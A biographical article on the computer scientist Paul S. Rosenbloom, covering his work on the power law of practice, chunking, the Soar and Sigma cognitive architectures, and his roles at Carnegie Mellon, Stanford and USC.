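# Paul S. Rosenbloom: a career in cognitive architecture, from Carnegie Mellon and Soar to USC and Sigma

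## Student years at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, 1972–1983

Paul S. Rosenbloom is an American computer scientist and cognitive scientist who has been a professor emeritus at the University of Southern California (USC) since 2022. With Allen Newell and John Laird he built Soar, a program meant to reproduce the general workings of a mind, and he later created another, Sigma. He has spent nearly fifty years studying how the parts of a mind fit together and whether a few general mechanisms can account for all of it, a problem that most AI researchers have set aside for narrower ones.

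Soar and Sigma are cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis, usually also a program, about the fixed structures that produce a mind when combined with knowledge and skills. On the usual view, which Taatgen describes in *Cognitive Architectures*, the architecture is a theory of innate capabilities, and everything else goes into its memories, where a modeler writes it or the system learns it. For example, a chess opening is knowledge, but the way memory stores and retrieves it is part of the architecture.

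Much of Rosenbloom's early work used productions, also called rules. A production is an if-then unit of knowledge that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the short-term store that holds the current situation and goals. For example, a rule might be "if the goal is to add two digits, and the digits are 3 and 4, then note that the sum is 7." When working memory contains that goal and those digits, the rule "fires" and adds the 7 to working memory. This change may cause other rules to match and fire. Because rules are largely independent, a system can gain a new one without anyone rewriting the rest, which made productions attractive to people interested in learning.

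### Training, and two years with little to show

Rosenbloom earned a BS in mathematical sciences at Stanford in 1976, then an MS (1978) and a PhD (1983) in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019). Stanford had no undergraduate computer science major at the time, and his degree combined mathematics, computing, operations research and statistics. In his memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025), Rosenbloom recalls learning from honors courses that mathematics did not come naturally enough to him to be a career. By his account, he first heard of Carnegie Mellon late in his degree, when a survey course on AI included a video of Allen Newell talking about speech understanding. He chose Carnegie Mellon over MIT and Stanford.

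Newell was one of the founders of AI. In the 1950s he, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and the General Problem Solver, an attempt at a single program for many kinds of problem. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces almost everything Newell did to one question, the nature of the mind. He became Rosenbloom's adviser only after a delay, because he was on sabbatical in Rosenbloom's first year.

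Rosenbloom spent 1976–77 working with Doug Lenat on a project that eventually became Eurisko, a program for discovering new concepts and rules of thumb. The project produced little while he was there. He then joined Newell's Instructable Production System project, whose members wanted to build a rule-based system that would learn job-shop scheduling (deciding which machine handles which order, and when) from instructions in English, without anyone having to program it. Newell later called the project a classic failure. The team published one paper on its plans and a retrospective, but no papers of results in between, and Rosenbloom now thinks the goal was several decades premature. At the time, he helped program a small piece of one of the OPS languages, the rule-based systems on which the project ran. The languages outlived the project, and one of them, OPS5, ran a number of commercial expert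 systems in the 1980s, using an efficient method called Rete to match many rules against working memory.

In 1978–79 Rosenbloom was a visiting graduate student in psychology at the University of California, San Diego, working with Don Norman. He went largely for personal reasons, but was lucky to be there when Jay McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton were starting their work on "parallel distributed processing". This work revived neural networks, in which many simple units pass numerical signals to one another. Hinton later served on Rosenbloom's thesis committee.

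The year gave him the idea for a hybrid system, XAPS (eXperimental Activation-based Production System), which went through three versions. Rules in the first versions created symbols in working memory and also steered activation, a neural-style quantity that flowed among the symbols. Rosenbloom came to believe that unconstrained activation could sometimes give a programmer magical-looking results but more often produced an uncontrollable mess. He thinks such numbers need to be constrained by probability theory or shaped by a learning algorithm, and he had neither. (He returned to mixing symbols with numbers decades later, in Sigma.) By the time he was back in Pittsburgh in 1979, he had little sense of where to take XAPS next.

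### The power law of practice

Newell gave Rosenbloom a direction by asking him to help with a paper on practice, which Newell had agreed to write for a symposium that the psychologist John Anderson was organizing at Carnegie Mellon for the spring of 1980. Their chapter, *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, opens Anderson's collection *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981).

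Newell and Rosenbloom studied a pattern that psychologists had known about since 1926 but mostly ignored. Snoddy published data that year on people tracing mazes that they could see only in a mirror. When the logarithm of their performance is plotted against the logarithm of the trial number, the points fall close to a straight line. Newell and Rosenbloom found only one earlier model that offered an explanation, and a long recent review of learning curves had dismissed the pattern. Specialists associated it with skills of hand and eye. Newell and Rosenbloom set out to show that it holds for practice of every kind, and gathered curves from mirror tracing, cigar making, reading inverted text, scanning a display for targets and other tasks. They concentrated on the time a task takes at roughly constant accuracy, since people can always go faster by making more mistakes.

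The simple form of the law is

T = B·N^(−α)

where T is the time to perform the task, N is the number of times the person has performed it, B is the time on the first trial, and α (alpha) sets how steeply the time falls. Suppose B is 10 seconds and α is 0.4. Every tenfold increase in practice then multiplies the time by the same factor, about 0.4, so the second improvement of 60 percent takes ten times as much practice as the first.

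Real curves bend away from the straight line at both ends, and the general form allows for this:

T = A + B(N + E)^(−α)

A is the asymptote, the time that the person cannot beat with any amount of practice. E is the number of trials of relevant practice the person had before the experiment. In this form B is a scale factor and no longer equals the time for the first trial. The table shows both forms with invented values, using A = 1 second and E = 9 trials for the general form.

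| Trial (N) | Simple law, seconds | General law, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Prior practice flattens the start of the general curve, because the learner has already made nine trials' worth of the easy gains, and the asymptote flattens the end.

Newell and Rosenbloom compared power laws with two rival families, the hyperbola, which is the general power law with α fixed at 1, and the exponential, T = A + B·e^(−αN). The exponential matters more because it implies a different kind of learning. Under an exponential, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks as practice goes on. Newell and Rosenbloom concluded that the curves were power laws throughout.

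The chapter has collected more than 3,000 citations. In 2006 a psychology journal marked the chapter's twenty-fifth anniversary with a special issue, to which Rosenbloom contributed a retrospective, *A cognitive odyssey*. He writes that nearly all the intellectual work was Newell's, "with me very much in a junior support role". His main job was to write software that searched for the best-fitting version of each curve, which no standard package did at the time.

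### The case for an exponential

In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort made the most damaging criticism, that the evidence for the law came from averaged data. They fitted power and exponential functions to 40 sets of unaveraged data, which contained 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every set. Averaging the same kind of data shifted the result toward the power law.

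For example, suppose two learners both start at 10 seconds and improve exponentially, one by about 10 percent a trial and the other by about 1 percent. At first, their average time falls by 5.5 percent a trial. After fifty trials, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the slow one accounts for nearly all of the average, which now falls by only 1.1 percent a trial. Each learner is still improving at the same percentage rate, but the averaged curve slows as a power law does. If everyone in a group starts from the same time and their learning rates follow a gamma distribution (a common lopsided bell shape), the average of their exponential curves is exactly a power function with prior practice E.

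So the two camps can both be right about their own data. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* reconciles them this way, citing simulations in which averages of exponential curves came out as power functions. In *Human learning*, published in the anniversary issue, Karl Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu discussed a related alternative, that what looks like one power law is several exponential processes running on different time scales. Averaging over people cannot fully explain the power law, though, because the Snoddy curve that opens Newell and Rosenbloom's evidence comes from a single subject.

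Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort later amended their own position in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), written with Nathan Evans. They pointed out that power and exponential functions share the strong assumption that the largest gains in speed come first. When they allowed for a slow start, a "delayed exponential" performed best in a clear majority of the experimental setups they examined. In his memoir, Rosenbloom acknowledges that others have disputed both the law and his explanation of it, but he does not argue the point.

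On this evidence, the power law describes averages well but is probably the wrong law for most individuals. Newell and Rosenbloom wanted to infer from a universal curve what mechanism must produce it, and this evidence weakens that inference. It does less damage to the mechanism's value in AI, which depends on whether it works.

### Chunking, and a year of being stuck

The mechanism was chunking, a word psychologists had used since George Miller's 1956 work for the way people bind several items in memory into one. Newell and Rosenbloom extended it from items to procedures. In *Learning by Chunking* (1982), Rosenbloom and Newell set out three assumptions: a person handles a chunk faster than its separate parts, acquires chunks at a roughly constant rate, and meets any particular large pattern less often than a small one. Later chunks therefore help much less often than early ones, so improvement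 slows.

They tested this on a task devised by the psychologist Robert Seibel. Ten lights sit above ten buttons, some come on, and the subject presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible patterns, excluding the one with no lights on. A particular on-off combination of two lights appears on about one trial in four, one of five lights on about one in 32, and one of all ten on one in 1,023. Human subjects were still improving after tens of thousands of trials.

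The second version of the architecture, Xaps2, at first handled one light at a time. It found the next lit light, converted it into a button, pressed the button, and repeated the loop. Whenever it handled two patterns in succession within a trial, the architecture automatically built a chunk out of three new productions. The first recognized the two patterns of lights as a single larger pattern, the second translated that into a pattern of buttons, and the third unpacked the buttons into presses. After that, the pair took one pass through the loop instead of two. Rosenbloom and Newell estimated that a trial took 13 cycles plus 31 for each pattern, so four separate lights would take 137 cycles, two chunks of two lights 75, and one chunk of four lights 44.

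Chunking produced a simulated practice curve that followed a power law, but the demonstration was limited. The full program needed so much computation that it completed only nine trials, with five lights for the left hand. The long curve, 72,633 trials, came from a less demanding simulation that tracked which chunks the program would have and estimated the cycles. The program also learned far too fast, mastering everything within about four passes through the patterns, so Rosenbloom and Newell set the speed by hand, allowing it to learn at only one opportunity in a hundred.

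Xaps2 also learned only from patterns that followed one another in this task. Rosenbloom wanted a mechanism that would work for any task, creating the right rules at the right moments and using them later without being told to. It was easy to build a rule that compressed earlier steps but hard to know when to build it. He recalls at least a year of essentially no progress, much of it spent pacing his office or walking in a nearby park.

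Rosenbloom instead put much of his energy into Othello, a board game where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. He had begun a program called Iago in San Diego, annoyed by how badly the one on the laboratory's computer played. Iago searched possible sequences of moves using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. It scored positions mainly on stability (discs the opponent can never flip back) and mobility (how many moves each side has available). It won the Santa Cruz Open Machine Othello Tournament while running on a mainframe in Pittsburgh, controlled from a terminal in California. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* accepted Rosenbloom's paper on the program, *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (1982), without changes, and the faculty accepted the work in place of one of his qualifying requirements. Two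 fellow students, Bruce Ladendorf and Charles Leiserson, had worked on Iago with him. On bad advice, he thanked them in the acknowledgements when he should have made them co-authors, and he formally apologizes for this in the memoir.

### Learning from impasses

The solution to the chunking problem was to tie learning to impasses, points at which the system's knowledge does not determine what to do next. In Rosenbloom's new version, chunking turns the steps used to resolve an impasse into a rule that later does the same work in one step. For example, a program calling an elevator might not know which button to press on a badly designed panel where the lower button means "up". Once it works this out, chunking gives it a rule to press the lower button when it needs to go up.

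1. Working memory holds the goal of going up. No rule says which button to press, so the program reaches an impasse.
2. The program takes on a subgoal, finding the button. Several rules fire: one notes where the "up" button would normally be, another notes that this panel is reversed, and another picks the lower button.
3. That answer fills the gap and the impasse ends.
4. The architecture builds a new rule from what the subgoal started with and what it produced: if the goal is to go up and the panel is reversed, press the lower button.
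5. The next time the situation arises, the new rule fires at once. The gap never opens and the program skips the intermediate steps.

This handles timing without any knowledge of elevators. An impasse shows that the system lacks something, and resolving it shows that the system now has it. The steps in between are the ones worth compressing. Reuse is also automatic, because the new rule supplies its answer at the point where the system would otherwise have got stuck. Rosenbloom calls this the first major architectural insight of his career. He writes that he reached this result himself, though Newell guided the process.

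He put it into the third version, Xaps3, which required giving up activation, although the "A" stayed in the name. Activation levels had influenced the architecture's decisions, but the rules could not examine them, so a rule built from the visible contents of working memory could miss part of what had produced the result. Laird and Rosenbloom describe activation in XAPS as a dead end. Xaps3 used goals and a restricted kind of impasse instead.

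Rosenbloom's dissertation, *The Chunking of Goal Hierarchies* (1983), combined this mechanism with a second psychological phenomenon, stimulus-response compatibility. For example, people respond faster and make fewer errors when the upper elevator button means "up" than when the two buttons are swapped. Psychologists had known of such effects for decades but had no theory that worked across tasks. Rosenbloom wrote short hypothetical programs for the tasks in many published experiments and found that the number of steps in each program predicted the differences in people's response times. People respond more slowly to swapped buttons because the mind must carry out an extra step.

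Once recast as goals and subgoals, these programs could run in Xaps3, where chunking gradually compressed them. One architecture could then model both how an awkward arrangement hurts performance and how practice improves it. With no further work, it could also model the two together, as when someone uses the swapped panel day after day. Bonnie John, a later student of Newell's, applied the compatibility theory to the study of how people use computers. Rosenbloom did not pursue that theory, but he kept the part of his thesis on chunking, which he and Laird were soon adapting for Soar.

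## Building Soar with Laird and Newell, 1983–1998

When Rosenbloom finished his dissertation in 1983, he was about to accept a post at the University of California, Berkeley. Newell asked him to stay at Carnegie Mellon and work on Soar with him and John Laird, another of Newell's students. Rosenbloom agreed, and spent 1983–84 there as a research computer scientist, a junior position that depended on grants.

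According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Newell began Soar in 1982 as a problem solver that did not learn. The name originally stood for "State, Operator And Result". They had shown that one program could carry out many standard search methods, depending on the knowledge it had, and Laird had given it a general way of handling impasses. Rosenbloom contributed chunking, which carried over to Soar after some reworking because his own Xaps3 also used rules and impasses. He and Laird both supplied ideas for the combined system, but Laird led the programming, and Rosenbloom calls the implementation "really his baby". Laird's *Soar User's Manual* describes a fourth version, available from January 1986 in four dialects of Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time.

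### Stanford and the move to USC

Rosenbloom stayed in Pittsburgh for only a year. He wanted to return to California, and in 1984 he became an assistant professor of computer science and psychology at Stanford. Laird left at the same time for Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and later moved to the University of Michigan. Newell was so worried about losing them that he told them staying was in the national interest. The three continued to run the project together from separate institutions.

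Rosenbloom's joint appointment in psychology and computer science was a poor fit, though it had seemed ideal for someone working across both fields. By his third-year renewal, the psychology department did not want him to continue. He suspects that his work seemed too loosely tied to human thought, since he ran no experiments on people. He fitted somewhat better in computer science, though the AI group there worked in a different style. He could have kept that half of the job for at least a few more years, but he left in 1987 for personal reasons.

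He joined USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) as a project leader. He became a research assistant professor at the university in 1988 and a tenured associate professor in 1991.

### How early Soar solved a problem

Soar treats every task as a search in a problem space, a set of possible states and the operators that lead from one to another. In chess, the states are positions and the operators are legal moves. Early Soar kept all its long-term knowledge as rules. Rules could propose operators and add preferences about them to working memory, for example that an operator was acceptable or that it was better than another.

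Each decision had two phases. First, all matching rules fired, until no more could. A fixed procedure then read the preferences and selected an operator if they settled the choice. If they did not, Soar had reached an impasse. There were four kinds:

- In a tie, several candidates remained and nothing ranked them.
- In a conflict, the preferences contradicted each other, making each of two candidates better than the other.
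- In a rejection, the preferences ruled out every candidate.
- In a no-change impasse, the rules suggested no next step.

When Soar lacked the knowledge to continue, it reached an impasse and created a subgoal to resolve it. It could use all its knowledge and problem-solving methods on that subgoal, and if it reached another impasse, it created another subgoal inside the first. Laird called this universal subgoaling. Because the architecture created subgoals automatically, programmers did not have to anticipate where the system would need them.

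For example, suppose that blocks A, B and C are on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Rules propose two moves, A onto B and B onto C. Moving A first is a mistake, because B then has a block on top of it and cannot move until A comes off again. Without a rule for choosing, Soar works as follows:

1. Both moves are acceptable and no preference ranks them, so Soar reaches a tie and creates a subgoal to break it.
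2. In the subgoal, Soar sets out to evaluate B onto C. No rule gives the value of that move, which causes a second impasse and a second subgoal.
3. Soar tries the move on an internal copy of the blocks. With B on C, it can put A on B, which completes the tower.
4. This success produces a preference for B onto C. The tie ends, both subgoals disappear, and Soar makes the move.
5. Chunking builds a new rule. Its conditions are the facts that existed before the subgoal and that Soar used in reaching the answer. Its action is the resulting preference.

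Chunking also replaces the labels of particular objects with variables. The new rule is roughly "if x belongs on y, z belongs on x, nothing is on top of any of them, and moving x onto y is a possible move, prefer that move." It leaves out the blocks' colors because Soar never used them. The next time Soar faces the same kind of choice, even with different blocks, this rule fires in the first phase of the decision, so no tie arises.

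### What Soar could learn

Soar's designers wanted chunking to be its only learning mechanism, for every kind of task. In the first paper on Soar with chunking, *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (1984), Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell tested it on tic-tac-toe, the Eight Puzzle (sliding eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame) and part of the commercial task of configuring computers. Soar improved with practice on the tasks, and what it learned in one situation helped in others.

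The computer-configuration work grew into R1-Soar, which Rosenbloom and four colleagues described in 1985. R1 was John McDermott's expert system for configuring Digital Equipment Corporation orders. In R1-Soar, the states were partly configured computers and most operators added components. The system could plan a configuration by search, and chunking then turned the results into rules that acted directly. This was important because R1 did skilled work for a real company, which was harder for critics to dismiss as a toy problem than a puzzle was. However, R1-Soar reproduced only part of R1.

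In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) examined the Eight Puzzle in much more detail. The paper appeared in the first issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in January 1986. Richard Korf had shown that, for a given final arrangement, a table of 35 move sequences was enough to solve the puzzle from any solvable starting position. Each sequence puts one more tile in place and restores any earlier tiles it disturbs. Korf used one specialized program to find the sequences and another to apply them. Without any change to its architecture, Soar learned the equivalent of the table as a collection of small rules that each chose the next move.

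Laird and colleagues calculated that Soar would need 170 rules if nothing it learned for one sequence helped with another, assuming it already knew not to undo its last move. It needed only 61, which it learned in three carefully chosen trials. Many rules also worked when the same pattern of moves appeared elsewhere on the board, was rotated or reflected, or involved a different tile.

This result had two important limits. Soar was too slow to find the longer sequences by itself, so a person told it which move to evaluate first at each choice, and Soar searched until it had confirmed that the move worked. The experiment therefore shows that chunking could store and generalize solutions, but not that Soar could discover all of them. The transfer also depended on how the programmers had described the board. Korf's program listed positions by tile number. With that description, Soar could not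 have looked at a tile's position without also looking at its number, so its rules would have applied only to particular tiles.

Laird and colleagues also found that Soar could learn rules that jumped directly to the state in which the next tile was in place. On a physical puzzle, its internal state would then show tiles as moved when it had never touched them. They had no general solution to this problem and turned off chunking for that part of the task.

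Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom made Soar widely known with "Soar: An Architecture for General Intelligence", a 1986 report that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1987. It was the first journal article to present the whole architecture, including learning, and it has more than 4,000 citations. By this time, Soar had also handled the Tower of Hanoi, logical syllogisms and number-sequence problems. This range is evidence that one small set of mechanisms can do many things. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, since people had to write the problem spaces for each task. Laird and colleagues acknowledged that Soar could not yet learn new problem spaces or new ways of representing a problem.

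### When learning makes the system slower

A learned rule saves steps, but Soar must keep checking whether the rule applies, and this can take more time than the rule saves. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured this on eight tasks in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. Newell and Rosenbloom co-advised Milind Tambe, who was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Learning greatly reduced the number of actions in all eight tasks, but in four, the total time Soar spent matching rules did not fall, and in three of those it clearly rose. The worst was a magic-square problem, where Soar needed about one-seventh as many actions but each took 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall.

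A grid where each point connects to four neighbors illustrates the cause. Soar might learn the rule "if four connections in a row lead from here to the destination, take the first." To test it, Soar follows every possible path of four steps, which creates 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. When Soar solved the original problem with guidance, it created only four at each step.

Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting how programmers describe a task, so that no attribute of an object can have more than one value. A grid point could no longer have four "connected" neighbors. It would have one neighbor "up", one "down", one "left" and one "right". Soar would then learn a rule for a specific route, such as up, right, up, right, which takes only four partial matches to test. The price is generality, because Soar needs 25 such rules to cover what the single rule covered. Even so, this is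 a good trade. For a path of p steps, the costs in partial matches are:

- one general rule: (4^(p+1) − 4)/3
- all the specific rules together: p(p + 1)²

For four steps, this gives 340 against 100. For ten steps, it gives about 1.4 million against 1,210.

The table shows total running times in seconds for five tasks, which include work other than matching.

| Task | Original description, before and after learning | Restricted description, before and after learning | Rules learned, original and restricted |
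|---|---|---|---|
| Two queens | 4.5 → 13.5 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 3, 3 |
| Magic square | 13.9 → 18.7 | 12.6 → 2.7 | 5, 5 |
| Eight Puzzle | 28.7 → 34.6 | 26.7 → 8.9 | 11, 86 |
| Grid | 23.4 → 12.7 | 19.8 → 3.1 | 17, 142 |
| Farmer | 26.9 → 4.4 | 20.3 → 2.1 | 14, 14 |

Tambe and colleagues considered other remedies, such as deleting rules that were slow to match or abandoning a match after a time limit. They rejected the time limit because it might stop, at a critical moment, a rule that controls an important device. Soar also could not reason about the drawbacks and benefits of its rules, because it had no access to their contents.

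They found the problem in only these four of the several dozen tasks in the project's history. The remedy worked on them, but the experimenters chose the extra training problems by hand, and rules with very many conditions could still be slow. Rosenbloom kept working on reducing the computation that learned rules required with Jihie Kim, a doctoral student at USC, and they published another paper on it in 2000.

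### Soar as a theory of the mind

Newell wanted Soar to do more than solve puzzles. In his 1987 William James Lectures at Harvard, which became the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that psychology was ready for theories that explain the whole range of human thought with a single set of mechanisms, and he used Soar as his example. He proposed that Soar's parts have counterparts in people, and that a person takes about 50 milliseconds to select and apply one simple operator. *Science* ran two articles on the idea, and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, telephoned Rosenbloom to learn more. By the early 1990s, more than a hundred researchers had joined the Soar community.

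One published criticism of Soar is that it is unclear what the theory claims. Soar is a program, and some of its code is there only to make it run. Cooper and colleagues, who tried to specify Soar formally in 1996, pointed out that the line between the architecture and the details of its implementation is blurred. If Soar's behavior differs from people's, its builders can therefore blame a programming detail and keep the theory.

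Rosenbloom accepts that the line is blurred, but he replies that a program like Soar contains two architectures, the complete body of fixed code and a more abstract core that embodies the theory. Programmers can therefore change code outside the core without changing the theory. This distinction is reasonable, but the criticism stands until someone establishes which parts of Soar belong to the core.

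Learning facts was a more specific problem. Suppose Soar reads that a friend's birthday is in May and chunking simply copies this into a rule. The rule's conditions will include the fact itself, so it can fire only when the fact is already in working memory, which makes it useless for recall. In 1987, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell published a workaround called data chunking. Soar searched for a way to rebuild the fact from things it already knew, and chunking produced a rule that could recall the fact from a cue. Rosenbloom was delighted that this required no new mechanism. But Soar had to interrupt its other activities to memorize anything, whereas according to the theory, it should memorize while doing them.

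Newell died in 1992. Jill Fain Lehman, who had led the work on language in Soar, ran the Carnegie Mellon part of the project for a few years before it wound down. Laird continued the work at Michigan and Rosenbloom at ISI. In 1994, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Rosenbloom a Fellow.

### Simulated pilots and helicopter companies

By then, most of Rosenbloom's effort was going into military simulation. The armed forces trained in simulated battles that needed large numbers of aircraft, and existing programs could fly them only in a regimented way, under human supervision. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted simulated forces that behaved more like people. According to Rosenbloom's curriculum vitae, ISI received about $1.4 million for this work through the University of Michigan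 for 1992–95, and $5.2 million from DARPA for 1995–98.

The Michigan and ISI groups began by simulating pilots of fixed-wing aircraft. Laird's group continued with these, while Rosenbloom's switched to helicopter pilots and then to companies of helicopters with their commanders. Rosenbloom hired three researchers: Tambe, Randy Hill and Jonathan Gratch. A separate copy of Soar controlled each pilot and some of the commanders, and they coordinated by exchanging messages like those real crews send. This required Soar to act in real time and work with other agents.

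Teamwork was a separate problem because each pilot had to know what the others were trying to do. Tambe developed STEAM, a general framework for teamwork in which each agent keeps a model of its teammates and the goals they share. The same teamwork knowledge could then serve many missions.

The work led to Synthetic Theater of War '97, a 48-hour exercise that also trained active-duty personnel. It was the largest use of simulated agents in a joint battle exercise up to that time. Rosenbloom reports that important observers had the impression that people were controlling the vehicles, but he gives no controlled comparison with human pilots. The exercise showed that Soar could run many agents at once in a demanding setting outside the laboratory. Laird founded a company, SoarTech, to continue such applications.

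### Leaving Soar

By the end of the project, Rosenbloom had mixed feelings about military simulation, and his basic research had stalled. He spent a sabbatical trying to model emotions in Soar but produced little beyond a partial model of frustration. In 1998 he began moving into research planning at ISI, and Gratch took over his grant on emotion.

Rosenbloom left Soar mainly because he could not see how to improve it while keeping it simple. Soar had attracted him because many abilities emerged from one kind of long-term memory, one way of making decisions and one way of learning. By the late 1990s, he could not find any more abilities to produce this way.

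Laird gave up the requirement that Soar have only one module for each major capability. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists some of what he and his colleagues added:

- semantic memory, for facts
- episodic memory, for past experiences
- reinforcement learning, which adjusts preferences according to reward
- a spatial and visual system, which can also support mental imagery

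The new memories largely replaced data chunking, and they can work while Soar does other things. Laird's choice seems right on this point, since years of work on the simpler design had not solved the problem. That left open whether some other simple architecture could solve it, a question Rosenbloom returned to a decade later.

Soar is still under development after more than forty years, and it still learns new rules by chunking. Laird retired from Michigan in 2022 and now works on Soar at the Center for Integrated Cognition, which maintains the software and distributes it free. In 2024 he hosted the forty-fourth Soar Workshop. Researchers have built more than a hundred systems with Soar, including robots, video-game opponents and virtual humans, although most were for puzzles or toy tasks.

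## From research planning to the Sigma architecture at USC, 1998–2022

Herb Schorr, ISI's executive director, had suggested that Rosenbloom take a break from research and work on the institute's "new directions", which meant finding out where computing was heading and helping ISI move there. The break lasted almost ten years, during which ISI expected him not to lead his own research projects. According to Rosenbloom's curriculum vitae, he directed the effort from 2000 and became an associate director of ISI in 2002.

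In his memoir, Rosenbloom names as his most significant achievement of the period leading the writing of the proposal to the US Army that established USC's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) in 1999. Its founders wanted to improve military training by combining academic computer science with Hollywood storytelling. Rosenbloom had worked on a forerunner of the idea as a consultant to Paramount, alongside Dick Lindheim, a vice president there who became ICT's first executive director. ICT planned to build virtual humans that could talk to trainees face to face, whereas Soar's simulated pilots had never left their aircraft.

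USC offered Rosenbloom a leading role at ICT, but he declined. He had just started his new job at ISI, did not feel ready to lead an institute, and was wary of going back to military simulation. Several ISI colleagues, including Gratch and Hill, moved to ICT and built its first virtual humans on Soar.

His other projects ranged from automated building construction to teams of robots, software agents and people, though some were unsuccessful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he and Yigal Arens, a colleague at ISI, ran a workshop on responding to unexpected events. He later began a proposal for a center that would simulate entire cities, including their buildings and populations, to prepare for threats. USC won a federal center for research on terrorism, but with different leaders and a different approach.

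Rosenbloom became ISI's deputy director in 2007 and hoped eventually to succeed Schorr. The two soon found that they disagreed about the job and the future of ISI, and Rosenbloom left before the end of the year. He spent the next year teaching, mainly introductory AI.

### Computing as a science

While planning research at ISI, Rosenbloom had wondered whether such different projects had anything in common beyond their use of computers. His answer became a book, *On Computing: The Fourth Great Scientific Domain* (2012). People usually divide science into the physical, life and social sciences, but he could find no standard definition that explained why these three belong together. He proposed that a great scientific domain is the understanding and shaping of a large, distinctive body of interacting structures and processes. Computing qualifies because it has its own structures (information)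 and processes (transformations of information). He then classified topics by how the domains relate to one another. In AI, for example, computers implement something from the social domain, where he places the mind. In human-computer interaction, computing and the social domain influence each other.

This definition makes mathematics a part of computing, which drew some of the strongest objections when he presented the idea at Carnegie Mellon. Rosenbloom replies that this follows from defining the domain by its informational structures. He adds that the domain could be called "information sciences" or "mathematical sciences", but he prefers "computing" because it covers processes as well. The reply is not very convincing, since a new name does not show that the two subjects belong together, and he admits that he already had computing in mind when he wrote the definition. *Nature* reviewed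 the book favorably, and USC based a required first-year course on it for a few years, until mixed reactions from students led the department to replace it with a more conventional course. The book had 81 citations by the time of his memoir. He had hoped to influence the whole field, but acknowledges that most of it paid little attention.

### Starting again at ICT

Rosenbloom had also thought of merging architectures like Soar with probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain knowledge as networks of variables. He had no research funding when he left ISI. In 2008 Hill, by then ICT's executive director, and Bill Swartout, its director of technology, offered to host his sabbatical and provide some unrestricted research money. He stayed at ICT, becoming a project leader in 2009 and director for cognitive architecture research in 2014.

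The result was Sigma, and he told Muehlhauser in *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures* (2013) that both the strengths and the weaknesses of Soar motivated it. He wanted to keep the simplicity of early Soar while covering the abilities that had led Laird toward separate modules. His curriculum vitae lists seven awards for this work from the Army, Navy and Air Force between 2009 and 2019, totaling about $8.6 million. Most of the money came from the Army through ICT, and it let him explore more or less whatever he thought Sigma needed.

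Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun (2017), in *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System*, set out four aims:

- Grand unification: the architecture should cover perception, movement and emotion as well as thought.
- Generic cognition: it should apply to both human and artificial minds.
- Functional elegance: many abilities should come from the interaction of a few general mechanisms.
- Sufficient efficiency: it should run fast enough for large experiments and for real-time uses such as virtual humans.

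Volkan Ustun was Rosenbloom's deputy on the project, and Abram Demski was one of its doctoral students. Rosenbloom wrote most of the program, in Lisp, after ten years away from programming. He had to learn about graphical models, a subject he says he never completely mastered. His biggest breakthrough came from a 2001 paper on factor graphs by three electrical engineers, Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger.

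### How Sigma works

A factor graph splits a function of many variables into a product of smaller functions. For example, y² + yz + 2xy + 2xz equals (2x + y)(y + z). Suppose each variable has ten possible values and someone wants the total of this function over all x and z for each y. Using the long form takes 1,000 evaluations. With the factored form, they can sum 2x + y over x, sum y + z over z, and multiply the two totals for each y. This takes 200 evaluations of simpler functions and ten multiplications.

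In the graph, every variable and every small function is a node, and the partial totals are messages that pass between nodes. In this procedure, called the sum-product algorithm, each node multiplies the messages that reach it, together with its own function if it has one, and then sums over any variables that the next node does not need.

Suppose A is the weather and B is whether someone takes an umbrella. The chances of rain and dry weather are f(A) = (0.6, 0.4), and the table g(A, B) holds what Sigma knows about umbrellas:

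| Weather | Takes umbrella | Leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The message to B adds up both kinds of weather:

- takes umbrella: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- leaves it: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38

Now suppose it is definitely raining, so f(A) = (1, 0), and the table contains only ones and zeros, with (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for dry weather. The sum becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for taking the umbrella and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for leaving it. The rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella" gives the same result. A rule is therefore a special case of the same calculation, so Sigma needs no separate machinery for rules.

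Messages can also travel backward. If Sigma detects an umbrella but cannot observe the weather, the message to A is (0.9, 0.2). Multiplying this by (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.54, 0.08), so the probability of rain rises from 60 to 87 percent. These numbers must follow the rules of probability, a constraint that activation in XAPS lacked.

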